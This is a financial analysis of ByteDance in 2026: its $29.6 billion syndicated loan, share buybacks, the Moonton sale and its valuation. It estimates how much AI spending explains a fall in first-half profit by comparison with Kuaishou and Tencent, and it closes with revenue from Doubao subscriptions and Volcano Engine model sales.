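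ByteDance's loan is syndicated, meaning that many banks provide it jointly. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated it. 信報's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, which cites Bloomberg, lists the largest Chinese lenders and one of the largest foreign ones.

| Lenders | Amount, $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Industrial and Commercial Bank of China | 3.0 |
| Bank of China | 2.5 |
| China Construction Bank | 1.5 |
| 12 other Chinese banks | 11.9 |
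| HSBC | 1.5 |
| 12 other foreign banks | 9.2 |
| Total | 29.6 |

Chinese banks provided 64% of the money, so ByteDance depends less on American and European lenders than one might expect from the names of the two coordinators. This could help the company if relations between China and the United States worsen.

The loan runs for three years, with an option to extend it to five. The reported terms include no collateral, so it is probably unsecured, and the banks would have no claim on particular assets if ByteDance failed to repay. Repaying the principal will use cash but won't reduce profit, because it doesn't count as an expense.

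### What the loan costs

ByteDance pays a floating interest rate of SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight, plus a margin of 0.68 percentage points. The margin on its previous offshore loan, $10.8 billion from about 20 banks in 2024, was 0.85 percentage points. On $29.6 billion, the lower margin saves ByteDance about $50 million a year.

ByteDance borrowed 2.7 times as much as it did in 2024. Dina writes that it borrowed 50% more at a lower price, but the 50% is the increase over the $20 billion it first sought.

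The margin is among the lowest that any Chinese technology company has paid on a similar loan, according to Wallstreetcn. Banks evidently thought ByteDance was very likely to repay. They may have seen the first-half results before the public did, but a small fall in profit wouldn't worry a lender much when the borrower still earns $20 billion in six months. The low margin also reflects a shortage of borrowers, since Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years.

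The total interest depends mostly on SOFR, which can change throughout the loan. If ByteDance draws the full amount, the interest at three possible levels of SOFR is as follows:

| SOFR | Interest per year | Six months' interest as a share of first-half profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3% | $1.09 billion | 2.7% |
| 4% | $1.39 billion | 3.5% |
| 5% | $1.68 billion | 4.2% |

At a SOFR of 4% and an assumed tax rate of 20%, interest on the loan would reduce net profit by about $0.55 billion every six months, or 2.8% of the $20 billion first-half profit. This estimate uses six months of interest to match the period the profit covers, and it accounts for the tax that companies usually save by paying interest.

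None of this interest was in the first-half results, because the parties signed the loan more than two months after the period ended. In later periods, depreciation on the equipment will be a much larger expense than the interest. If ByteDance spent the entire loan on servers with a five-year life, depreciation would be $5.9 billion a year, more than four times the interest at a SOFR of 4%.

### What the money is for

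The loan's stated use is "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that lets a company spend the money on almost anything. In June, Bloomberg's sources said it was unclear how ByteDance would use the funds.

Journalists have generally assumed that the loan is for AI. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) mentions the $70 billion spending plan straight after the loan, without saying that the loan will pay for it. 董 expects part of the money to support AI infrastructure. Dina writes that in ByteDance's case "general corporate purposes" currently means data centres. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody involved in the loan appears to have said it.

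Whether ByteDance would have borrowed without its AI plans matters more than which bills it paid with the loan, because using $6 billion of the loan to buy back shares would leave it $6 billion more of its own cash for servers. In the cash budget, ByteDance has no obvious need for a loan this large if it spends $30 billion, but if it spends $70 billion, it has a shortfall of about the amount it first tried to borrow. This is some evidence that in June it was preparing to spend well over $30 billion, in 2026 or soon after.

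It isn't strong evidence, because the final amount grew when banks offered more, and a company might borrow dollars at low interest just to hold them in reserve. ByteDance also had to consider its shareholders.

### Buybacks and the December deadline

ByteDance wants four more years, until 11 December 2030, to go public or let its outside shareholders sell their stakes, according to The Business Times. The existing deadline therefore falls in December 2026, three months after the company signed the loan.

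If outside shareholders own a third of ByteDance, buying all their shares at its current buyback valuation of about $400 billion would cost about $133 billion. That is more than four times the loan and nearly twice the highest spending figure for 2026. Many would presumably prefer to keep their shares, and the company probably expected support when it proposed the extension. Whether the shareholders have agreed to it doesn't seem to be public.

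The buyback ByteDance proposed in November is far smaller. The company offered investors $241.35 a share for up to $6 billion of stock, or about 25 million shares, roughly 1.5% of the company. Spending the full $6 billion in 2026 would reduce the surplus under the $30 billion budget from $18 billion to $12 billion and widen the gap under the $70 billion budget to $28 billion.

In October, ByteDance offered to buy back options from current and former employees at the same price, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动开启新一轮期权回购* (2026). Staff can sell back all their vested options from performance awards granted before 2026, but at first only 55% of those from later awards, a limit that rises by 15 percentage points a year. An employee with 1,000 vested options could initially receive up to $241,350 before tax for an older award, but about $132,700 for a new one. The limit delays some of ByteDance's cash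 payments, though the company may mainly want to give people a reason to stay.

ByteDance also told shareholders that it plans to offer its AI staff 300 million shares that track the value of the AI business. If these are the virtual Doubao shares it has been buying back at $13.08 each, they are worth about $3.9 billion. Paying staff in these shares saves cash now, but ByteDance will need cash later if it keeps buying the shares back.

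### Selling Moonton

Moonton makes *Mobile Legends: Bang Bang*, a mobile game popular in South-east Asia. ByteDance bought the company in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion. In March 2026 it agreed to sell Moonton for more than $6 billion to Savvy Games Group, which is owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

As of 5 December, neither ByteDance nor Saudi Arabia's Savvy seems to have announced that the sale of Moonton has closed. Chinese regulators completed their antitrust review on 29 October, and the market regulator disclosed the unconditional approval on 6 November, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s sale of Moonton to Saudi Arabia’s Savvy clears Chinese antitrust review* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动出售沐瞳科技获市场监管总局批准，交易价格超 60 亿美元*, notes that the sale still had to meet other conditions in the contract. Chinese commentary sometimes treats the sale as finished. In June, 象先志 (2026)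 wrote in *字节阿里，都“退游”了* that ByteDance had just sold Moonton and that the proceeds would provide considerable funding for its AI strategy.

When the deal closes, the $6 billion will cover about a fifth of a $30 billion budget, or a twelfth of a $70 billion one. It would also roughly offset the investor buyback.

The Moonton sale could make ByteDance's next profit figure misleading. A company that sells a business records a gain if the price exceeds the business's value in its accounts. If ByteDance still values Moonton at about the $4 billion it paid, the gain will be at least $2 billion before tax, or 10% of its first-half profit. That could be enough to turn a single-digit fall in half-yearly profit into a rise, even if AI costs keep growing as fast as before. Some profit measures exclude such gains, but it isn't clear whether The Information's does.

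ByteDance's 50% gain on Moonton over five years works out to about 8% a year, which 象先志 notes is less than the rise in the price ByteDance pays for its employees' options. ByteDance had been expected to leave much of the games business since 2023, so the need for AI money may have influenced the sale without being the original reason for it.

### ByteDance's valuation

In September, Meta was worth about $1.7 trillion, or 2.7 times CapLight's $630 billion estimate for ByteDance, although ByteDance's first-half revenue was slightly higher than Meta's. 董 points out the valuation gap but doesn't explain it.

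Meta's higher profitability could account for much of the gap between the two companies' valuations relative to sales. CapLight's estimate of ByteDance's value is about 16 times its annual profit, if that profit is $40 billion. To have the same ratio, Meta would have to earn about $108 billion a year, or 46% of its revenue. Meta has long kept a much larger share of its revenue as profit than ByteDance's 16.7%, so investors have good reason to pay more for each dollar of its sales. But a 46% margin would be very high even for Meta, so some of the gap probably has other causes.

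ByteDance may be valued below Meta partly because its shares are hard to sell. Meta's shareholders can sell on any trading day, while ByteDance's have to find a private buyer or wait for a buyback. If this makes the shares 25% cheaper, an otherwise identical listed company would be worth $840 billion, still half as much as Meta. Investors may also worry about politics. ByteDance has had to give up control of TikTok's American data security unit, and American export rules limit the chips it can use.

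The buyback values ByteDance much lower than CapLight does. If the buyback price of $241.35 a share implies a valuation of $400 billion, CapLight's $630 billion implies about $380 a share. A shareholder who could sell at $380 would have little reason to accept the company's offer. CapLight's estimate may reflect a few small trades at prices that an investor selling a large stake couldn't get. However, ByteDance sets the buyback price itself and pays less if that price is low.

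The buyback price also can't reflect how investors reacted to the reported fall in profit. According to 凤凰网科技, the price was already circulating in early September, before The Information published its article.

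## Whether AI spending explains the fall

Higher AI costs probably lowered ByteDance's net profit for the first half of 2026 by $2 billion to $5 billion, judging by the published accounts of two Chinese rivals. The company earned $6 billion to $9 billion less than it would have at its old margin, so AI could explain anywhere from about a quarter to most of the shortfall. Slower growth in China and rapid expansion abroad may explain much of the rest.

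As with depreciation, any other cost adds to the shortfall only if it is a larger share of revenue than it was a year earlier.

### Slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce

In an April reply reported by The Standard, Douyin vice-president Li Liang partly blamed slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce for the lower operating margin in late 2025. Growth seems to have slowed further since then. *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), estimates that the value of goods sold through Douyin rose by about 15% in the first half of 2026, compared with nearly 30% in 2025. It also estimates that growth in Douyin's local services, such as restaurant deals, fell from 50% to about 30%. The columnist adds that ByteDance had recently lowered its full-year targets for both businesses.

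The column doesn't explain where these estimates come from, but its growth rates for the whole company are consistent with the leaked total if the Chinese rate is in yuan. It puts revenue growth at under 20% in China and possibly over 40% abroad. If ByteDance earned 30% of its revenue abroad, growth of exactly 20% and 40% would give only 26% for the group, less than the reported growth of 30%. The stronger yuan closes that gap by turning 20% growth in yuan into about 27% in dollars.

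Slower growth in merchants' sales reduces ByteDance's margin if the company had already hired staff and bought equipment for faster growth. It doesn't reduce profit by itself, since merchants were still selling more than they had a year earlier.

If commissions and merchants' advertising make up a third of ByteDance's Chinese revenue, they brought in about $21.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Growth of 15% instead of 30% would leave revenue $3.2 billion lower. If ByteDance cut none of its planned costs, its profit after 20% tax would be $2.6 billion lower. About $0.7 billion of that is profit ByteDance would lose on the lower revenue even at its old margin, so the slowdown would explain nearly $1.9 billion of the shortfall. If ByteDance cut its costs by half of the missing revenue, the slowdown would explain only a little over $0.5 billion.

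ByteDance doesn't publish e-commerce revenue, so the one-third is a guess. At a sixth of Chinese revenue, the effect would be half as large.

### The cost of expanding TikTok Shop

TikTok Shop's sales grew by nearly 70% in 2025, according to China Daily. *Chinese tech giant ByteDance (字节跳动) Reportedly Sees Overseas Revenue Share Surpass 30%* (Zhang, 2026) gives growth of 108% in the United States and more than 100% in Europe. Sales grew 25-fold in Brazil within three months of the launch there, and 20-fold in Japan within four. The article is labelled "AI Author", so its figures need some caution. Such multiples are also a poor guide to the amount of money involved, because a new shop starts from almost nothing.

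No comparable figure for 2026 seems to be public. A summary above the Huxiu column dates the 70% growth to the first half of 2026, but the column itself dates it to 2025.

Opening in a new country usually costs money before it earns any, because the company has to recruit merchants, arrange deliveries and persuade shoppers to try it, often with vouchers. At 2025's sales of nearly $100 billion, spending another 1% of sales on vouchers and free delivery would cost about $0.5 billion every six months, or $0.4 billion after tax. 董 reports that by September 2026 TikTok was also launching a programme to attract established brands to its American shop. That may have come too late to affect first-half profit.

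TikTok Shop may nevertheless have helped profit. Yang's source said the growth of TikTok's e-commerce supported expansion and profitability abroad in 2025. TikTok Shop can lose money in Brazil while earning more than enough in its older markets to cover the loss.

Overseas growth could lower the group's margin even without new losses. Suppose ByteDance's overseas share of revenue rose from 28–30% in the first half of 2025 to 33% a year later, and it made no profit abroad in either period. The share of revenue from its profitable Chinese business would then fall from 70–72% to 67%. That shift alone would make net profit $1.1 billion to $2 billion lower than at the old margin. The effect would be smaller if the overseas business made some profit.

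### Compliance costs and the American joint venture

ByteDance told shareholders to expect additional compliance costs abroad in 2026, according to Yang. Zhang names American data security as one of these costs. Neither gives an amount, but both expect the costs to reduce profit.

To take $1 billion off net profit, compliance costs would have had to grow by $1.25 billion before tax in the half-year, or about 3% of ByteDance's overseas revenue. That would pay for 12,500 more people for those six months, at $200,000 a year each. ByteDance could easily have had large one-off bills for lawyers and engineers from separating part of its American operation from the rest, but an increase on that scale seems unlikely.

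The separation took place in January 2026, when ByteDance sold 80% of the data security business to a joint venture but kept the operation that earns the revenue. According to Sacra, new investors, including Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake, hold 50% of the venture, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Oracle oversees the storage of American users' data, and the venture is to retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on that data.

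According to 董, the deal over TikTok in America mainly changed who does the data security work, so it would have removed little profit. If the work costs $1 billion a year and the venture now charges ByteDance $1.1 billion for it, ByteDance pays $100 million more than before but gets back about $20 million through its 19.9% stake. The net cost would be about $80 million a year, or $40 million in a half-year, which is far too small to notice in a profit of $20 billion.

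Sacra describes an arrangement less favourable to ByteDance, in which it receives about half or more of TikTok's American profit through licence fees and its stake. This is hard to reconcile with ByteDance keeping the operation that earns the revenue. Even if Sacra is right, the other owners' share may have been worth little in early 2026, because the American business was reportedly still losing money in 2025.

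The sale could also have raised first-half profit through a one-off gain, as the Moonton sale may do later. If so, profit without that gain would have fallen by more than the reported single-digit percentage. No sale price appears to be public.

### Short dramas and food delivery

Li also blamed investment in newer businesses, some of which have little to do with AI. One is Hongguo (红果), an app that shows short dramas for free and earns money from advertising and shopping. It had 168 million daily users in July, more than China's four largest long-video services combined, according to 钛媒体's *被红果改写的Q3财报季*. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was more than 5 billion yuan.

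钛媒体 argues that advertising already covers what ByteDance pays for the dramas. If the app instead spent twice what it earned, it would lose about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) in six months. That could help explain the fall in profit, but only if the loss had been much smaller relative to revenue a year earlier.

The effect of food delivery on ByteDance's profit is harder to judge. Chinese companies spent heavily on discounts during a price war in 2025, and the Huxiu columnist writes that ByteDance used it to expand further into local services. Results from the delivery company Meituan show how much a price war can distort a comparison between years. Its main local business made an operating profit of 5.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, after a loss of 14.1 billion a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *美团：第三季度收入1156亿元，同比增长21.6%* (2026).

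If ByteDance's discounts followed the same pattern, they would help explain its weaker margin in late 2025. They would be a poor explanation for the fall in profit in the first half of 2026, when smaller discounts might even have raised profit.

### What these causes add up to

| Possible cause | Likely effect on profit | Rough size, after tax |
|---|---|---:|
| Slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce | lower | $0.5 to $1.9 billion |
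| More of the revenue coming from abroad | lower | $1.1 to $2 billion if overseas sales earn nothing |
| Larger discounts at TikTok Shop | lower | $0.4 billion for each extra 1% of sales |
| Compliance costs abroad | lower | probably under $1 billion |
| American joint venture | either way | under $0.1 billion, apart from any one-off gain |
| Hongguo and local services | either way | unknown |

The causes whose size can be estimated could together explain about $1.5 billion to $5 billion of the fall. The total would reach $5 billion only if every assumption turned out badly for ByteDance. Even the $1.5 billion estimate assumes that the company makes no profit overseas, and if its overseas sales are profitable, the total could be below $1 billion.

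Subtracting these amounts from the shortfall would leave roughly $1 billion to $8 billion for AI, a range too wide to be much use. It would also assume that AI explains whatever the other causes don't. Companies that publish accounts offer a more direct way to estimate AI's effect.

### Kuaishou's first half

Kuaishou, Douyin's rival in short video, also develops its own AI, including the video generator Kling. Unlike ByteDance, it published a full income statement, which shows that its revenue rose by 2.4% in the first half of 2026 while its net profit fell by 32% (Kuaishou, 2026).

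| Billion yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Effect on profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 67.7 | 69.3 | +1.6 |
| Cost of revenue | 30.4 | 33.7 | −3.3 |
| Research and development | 6.7 | 8.2 | −1.5 |
| Marketing and administration | 22.1 | 21.9 | +0.2 |
| Other income and gains | 1.1 | 1.9 | +0.8 |
| Finance costs and losses of associated companies | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Tax | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
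| Net profit | 8.9 | 6.1 | −2.8 |

Much of the increase in costs appears to come from AI. The Standard (2026) reported that research and development spending rose by 34.7% in the second quarter, mainly because of AI and the cost of training models. Depreciation of property and equipment nearly doubled over the half-year, from 1.7 billion to 3.1 billion yuan. It doesn't have its own line in the table because companies spread it among their other costs.

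Excluding other income and gains, Kuaishou's operating profit fell by 3.0 billion yuan. Research and depreciation costs rose by a combined 2.9 billion, but that total counts depreciation on servers used for research twice, because it is also a research cost. If research costs already included all the extra depreciation, the combined increase would be only 1.5 billion. AI could therefore account for between half and nearly all of the fall, assuming that Kuaishou bought most of the new equipment for AI.

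Kling also brought in more than 850 million yuan of revenue in the second quarter, over three times as much as a year earlier. Without that increase, Kuaishou's total revenue would have fallen slightly.

Kuaishou's extra research and depreciation costs, after allowing for its 2.4% growth, came to between 2% and 4% of revenue. The same share of ByteDance's $120 billion in revenue would be $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion before tax, or $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion after tax at 20%.

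### Kuaishou's third quarter

Kuaishou's next results are a reason not to blame AI for every fall in profit. In the third quarter, revenue fell by 11.1% and the company made an operating loss of 635 million yuan, compared with an operating profit of 5.3 billion a year earlier. 钛媒体 attributes the loss to aggressive investment, mostly in Kling. But research and development spending rose by only about 1.5 billion yuan, a quarter of the 5.9 billion fall in operating profit, while revenue fell by about 3.9 billion.

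Kuaishou's managers emphasized their main business more than AI spending. Chief executive Cheng Yixiao cited a changing consumer environment and stronger competition, according to ITBear科技资讯's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's call with analysts. He said the company had managed its higher AI spending with financial discipline. The finance chief, Jin Bing, said merchants had cut their advertising as competition in e-commerce grew, 钛媒体 reports.

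Managers have a reason to blame the market instead of their own investments, but in this case the figures support them, since the advertising business shrank by 11.1% and live streaming by 19%. Someone who knew only that profit had collapsed while AI spending was rising would probably have guessed wrong about the main cause, and readers know little more than that about ByteDance.

Unlike Kuaishou, ByteDance was growing its revenue by 30%. ByteDance may also have caused some of Kuaishou's trouble, because its Hongguo app competes for the same viewers, and merchants who leave Kuaishou may well move their spending to Douyin.

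### Tencent's profit without AI

Tencent reports what its profit would have been without its new AI products, which include the assistant Yuanbao and the work tool WorkBuddy. A similar figure for ByteDance would help show whether AI spending explains its fall in profit. According to Tencent's results announcement, its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 68.1 billion yuan, down 6%, but would have been 83.3 billion, up 8%, without these products. They reduced its operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan.

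The growth rates in the announcement make it possible to estimate the same cost for earlier quarters.

| Billion yuan | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adjusted operating profit | 72.6 | 75.6 | 68.1 |
| The same without new AI products | about 77 | about 86 | 83.3 |
| Cost of new AI products | about 4.6 | about 10 | 15.2 |
| That cost as a share of revenue | 2.4% | 5.0% | 7.3% |

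The cost of Tencent's AI products rose by about 5 percentage points of revenue between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. An equal rise at ByteDance in the first half would be $6 billion before tax and $4.8 billion after it. But the third quarter came after ByteDance's first half, and Tencent's AI costs were rising quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, they were only 2.6 points above their level in the third quarter of 2025, which would be $2.5 billion after tax for ByteDance. The increase over the full year to the second quarter of 2026 was somewhat larger if the products cost Tencent less in the second quarter of 2025 than in the third.

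Tencent chose what to include in the 83.3 billion yuan figure, which excludes its new products but still reflects AI used elsewhere in the business. For example, AI raised the running costs of Tencent's advertising business, whose gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) fell from 57% to 52%, although the cost of short dramas also contributed. Tencent's adjusted profit also excludes share-based pay, so the estimate leaves out any shares given to AI researchers.

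The announcement supports the earlier finding that depreciation explains only part of AI's effect on profit. Tencent's quarterly research and development costs rose by about 9.6 billion yuan, or 42%. Depreciation of its property and equipment rose by 4.7 billion yuan, some of which is already included in the research figure. ByteDance probably also has large costs for researchers and computing that it must deduct from profit immediately.

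### Tencent's cash and net profit

Tencent's capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, 527% more than a year earlier. The percentage is so high partly because spending was unusually low in the same quarter of 2025. Over the first nine months, capital expenditure rose 179%, to 166.2 billion yuan.

AI spending reduced Tencent's cash much more than its profit. Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left from its business after payments for equipment, media content and leases, was minus 69.1 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). Without 86 billion yuan of advance payments for computing, it would have been plus 16.9 billion. These payments will lower profit only when Tencent uses the computing. Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%* likewise attributes the negative cash flow to AI spending.

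Tencent's net profit alone would not have shown this. Net profit attributable to shareholders rose by 0.8% in the quarter, even though unadjusted operating profit fell by 7%, because investment gains grew from 2.8 billion to 10.1 billion yuan. ByteDance also owns investments, and The Information reported only its net profit, so investment gains or losses could have hidden part of the effect of AI or exaggerated it.

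Tencent's first half is the best argument that AI spending alone doesn't explain ByteDance's fall. Tencent's revenue grew by 10% in those six months and its adjusted operating profit by 9%, calculated by subtracting the third quarter from the nine-month totals. Its adjusted operating margin fell only from 38.0% to 37.7%, although its AI products were costing around 10 billion yuan a quarter by the end of the period. Growth in its other businesses made up for nearly all of the added cost. ByteDance's net margin fell by at least five points in the same months, so either its AI costs rose much faster than Tencent's relative to revenue or its other businesses did less to offset them.

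### Alibaba, Meta and the need for cash

The table below covers the first half of 2026, with Tencent's and Kuaishou's figures converted at the average exchange rate for the period. The data for Alibaba come from the Huxiu column.

| Company | Revenue | Growth in revenue | Net profit | Net margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ByteDance | $120 billion | 30% | $20 billion, down 1% to 9% | 16.7% |
| Alibaba | $75.3 billion | about 10% | $5.3 billion | 7% |
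| Tencent | $58.5 billion | 10% | $16.6 billion, up 10% | 28% |
| Kuaishou | $10.1 billion | 2.4% | $0.9 billion, down 32% | 8.7% |

Profit rose at some companies investing in AI and fell at others. The differences among their businesses are large enough to explain much of this variation. Tencent earns a lot from games, which need few new servers when they sell well. Alibaba sells goods and cloud computing, and the delivery price war makes its results hard to compare between years. According to 钛媒体, the social network Weibo blamed the price war for a 33% fall in its advertising revenue from Alibaba, which had spent unusually heavily a year earlier.

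Meta, whose first-half revenue rose 30% to $117 billion, is closer to ByteDance in size and growth. But Meta can buy Nvidia's newest chips, while ByteDance has to find Chinese alternatives or rent computing abroad, so similar AI products can cost the two companies very different amounts.

Other Chinese companies also face pressure to spend. The Huxiu columnist expects Tencent and Alibaba each to spend more than 200 billion yuan on capital expenditure in 2026. According to 董, in September Alibaba was seeking about $10 billion from a share sale to pay for AI infrastructure, and the model developer Z.ai was raising $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds. Kuaishou brought outside investors, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, into Kling at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to 钛媒体.

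Alibaba's planned share sale equals about 13% of its first-half revenue, compared with 25% for ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan. So ByteDance was raising more even relative to its size, though it may spend some of the money on things other than AI. None of these deals shows that AI had already reduced any company's profit, because most of the depreciation on the new servers will come later.

### How much of the shortfall AI can explain

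AI reduced ByteDance's first-half profit by an estimated $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion based on Kuaishou's costs, or $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion based on Tencent's. The two ranges overlap, even though one uses lines in an income statement and the other uses managers' estimate of what their AI products cost. Both depend on ByteDance resembling its rivals.

ByteDance's AI costs may have grown faster than other companies'. Most of Doubao's many users probably pay nothing, and ByteDance gives its AI staff shares, which have been rising in price.

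ByteDance's equipment purchases are evidence against AI spending as the cause, because it wasn't obviously buying more for its size than Tencent or Kuaishou. If its capital expenditure was $15 billion in the first half, that was 12.5% of its revenue. Tencent spent 21%, and Kuaishou probably spent about the same share, judging by the growth in its property and equipment after adding back depreciation. However, ByteDance may rent more of its computing than they do, which would reduce its profit sooner.

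AI explains the whole shortfall only if ByteDance's pre-tax AI costs were $7.5 billion to $11 billion higher than if they had grown in line with revenue. That difference is 6% to 9% of revenue. Tencent's AI products took only 5 percentage points more of its revenue in the third quarter than a year earlier, even though its spending was surging. So AI probably explains around half of ByteDance's shortfall. It could explain nearly all of it if ByteDance's AI costs rose unusually fast, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

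The Information's headline claim that AI spending reduced profit is therefore very likely true. 董's stronger claim that AI was the main cause of the fall may also be true, but the evidence doesn't rule out that slower growth in China and expansion abroad together contributed as much.

ByteDance could settle most of the question by publishing its operating profit with and without AI products, as Tencent does, for the first halves of both 2025 and 2026. Both years are needed because the effect on profit growth depends on how much AI products cost a year earlier. Suppose they cost ByteDance $9 billion in the first half of 2026. They would explain $4.1 billion of the shortfall after tax if they had cost $3 billion a year earlier, but only about $1 billion if they had cost $6 billion.

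## What the spending has earned so far

By July 2026 ByteDance's sales of its AI models were running at about $4 billion a year, less than 2% of its revenue. Its largest return on AI probably comes from advertising and shopping, where nobody outside the company can measure it.

ByteDance can earn money from AI in four main ways. It sells subscriptions to the Doubao assistant, and Volcano Engine charges businesses for using its models and computers. Film-makers and advertisers pay to generate video with Seedance. AI can also raise revenue from ByteDance's older businesses by choosing advertisements better and making them cheaper to produce.

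### Advertising and shopping

Suppose an advertiser pays 2 yuan for each click, and 10 of every 1,000 people who see its advertisement click on it. ByteDance earns 20 yuan from those 1,000 views. If a better model picks viewers who are more likely to be interested and 11 of them click, ByteDance earns 22 yuan from the same number of views. AI can also make advertisements cheaper to produce. A merchant who used to pay 5,000 yuan for one video might generate ten for less, keep the best and spend the savings on showing it to more people.

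Even small improvements are valuable to a company of ByteDance's size, with revenue running at about $240 billion a year. If $200 billion of that comes from advertising and merchants' commissions, a 1% increase in those two sources brings in $2 billion at little extra cost, half as much as all its model sales.

ByteDance can measure how much a new model helps by trying it on one user in a hundred and comparing the results with those for other users. Outsiders see at most total revenue, which also rises when TikTok Shop opens in another country or the yuan gains value. If Tencent's advertising improves just as fast, ByteDance's better models may only stop advertisers from leaving, a benefit that wouldn't show up as growth.

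Doubao's contribution is partly hidden for the same reason. It has a shopping feature called "ask Doubao before you buy" and was testing group discounts at local businesses in June, according to China Entrepreneur magazine's *豆包收费，哪来的底气？* (2026). When a user asks Doubao about rice cookers and then buys one on Douyin, ByteDance may well count the commission as Douyin's. But that user might otherwise have searched on Douyin and seen several advertisements, so not all of the commission is extra revenue.

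### Doubao's users and subscribers

Doubao is China's most popular AI app by a wide margin. *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (杨, 2026) includes the research firm QuestMobile's September estimates of monthly users.

| Monthly users, millions | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubao | 345 | 382 | 419 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 166 | 167 | 158 |
| DeepSeek | 127 | 130 | 123 |

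However, the average time per Doubao user fell by 7.8% between June and September, to 132.5 minutes a month, while DeepSeek's average rose by 9.5% to 136.7 minutes, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Multiplying users by minutes gives a rise of only about 1% in total time spent in Doubao, although it gained 37 million users. The new users may be lighter users, which would hold down costs but also make them unlikely to pay.

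Doubao earned almost nothing directly in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) repeats a LatePost report that the app took in less than 1 million yuan a day from more than 200 million daily users, mostly in e-commerce commissions. That comes to less than $27 million over six months.

ByteDance began selling subscriptions on 24 June, a week before the half-year ended, so they can't have made any real difference to the reported profit. The three plans cost 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. According to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026), the cheapest plan gives access to the strongest model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, and at least five times the free allowance for office tasks. The 200-yuan plan has four times the cheapest plan's allowance and the 500-yuan plan has ten times. Subscribers who use the full allowance on either of these larger plans pay about a quarter less per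 task, and could be the least profitable customers. Students pay 38 yuan for up to six months.

As of late July, ByteDance had not disclosed how many people subscribe. Morgan Stanley estimates annual subscription revenue at $101 million to $1.5 billion, according to 凤凰网科技. The lower figure assumes that 0.3% of 345 million users pay, and the higher one assumes that 3% of 525 million do. Both imply slightly under $100 a year per subscriber, about the price of the cheapest plan when billed annually.

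Other evidence on whether people will pay is discouraging but weak. In an online poll in May, 88,000 of 91,000 respondents opposed paying, according to China Entrepreneur, but a company needs only a few per cent of its users to pay. In the Huxiu article *字节开始跟你算账了*, 黄青春 (2026) puts the average amount that Chinese users are willing to pay for AI at 48.3 yuan a month, below the price of the cheapest plan. That average is a poor guide to what an accountant or designer would pay for a tool that saves them hours of work each week.

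### Model sales through Volcano Engine

ByteDance announced in July that its large-model business had reached an annualised revenue of $4 billion, according to Caixin Global. The company calculated this by scaling average use in July up to a full year. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that ByteDance "now makes about $4bn a year from AI", which a reader could easily mistake for a year's actual sales.

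Sales in the first half were probably much lower than $2 billion. If they grew by 10% a month to reach $333 million in July, they totaled about $1.5 billion from January to June, or 1.2% of ByteDance's revenue. Volcano Engine also sells ordinary cloud services, and ByteDance doesn't publish Volcano Engine's total revenue.

ByteDance's estimated $4 billion in annual AI revenue leads the Chinese market but is far below the $105 billion that EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) gives for OpenAI and Anthropic together. ByteDance told Caixin Global that it earned more than all other Chinese model developers combined, without naming them. EconoTimes' figure for the other five Chinese companies is higher than ByteDance's, at $7 billion, but it includes some of Alibaba's cloud business, so the two comparisons may cover different things.

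Tokens are the most widely quoted measure of use. In June, people and companies used 180 trillion Doubao tokens a day, more than ten times as many as a year earlier. ByteDance probably earns nothing directly from most of them. In 2025, customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens, and Volcano Engine supplied 49.5% of them, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). That is an average of 2.6 trillion a day from Volcano Engine, while total use of Doubao's models in the middle of that year was up to 18 trillion a day. Roughly 15% of the total went to cloud customers, and ByteDance's own apps presumably used most of the rest.

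The average price of a token depends on how the customer uses the model. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million tokens of new text it reads, 1.2 yuan per million for text it has recently processed and stored, and 30 yuan per million for text it writes. An AI agent writing software rereads the same files at every step, so most of its tokens are charged at the stored-text rate. If 92% are stored text, 6.5% new text and 1.5% output, the average price is 1.94 yuan per million tokens. Volcano Engine's own figure for coding and agent work is 1.96 yuan, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*.

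These figures make the $4 billion plausible. If cloud customers still make up 15% of use, they now buy about 26 trillion tokens a day. At 1.96 yuan per million tokens, that comes to $2.8 billion a year, and video generation and higher-priced tasks could account for the rest.

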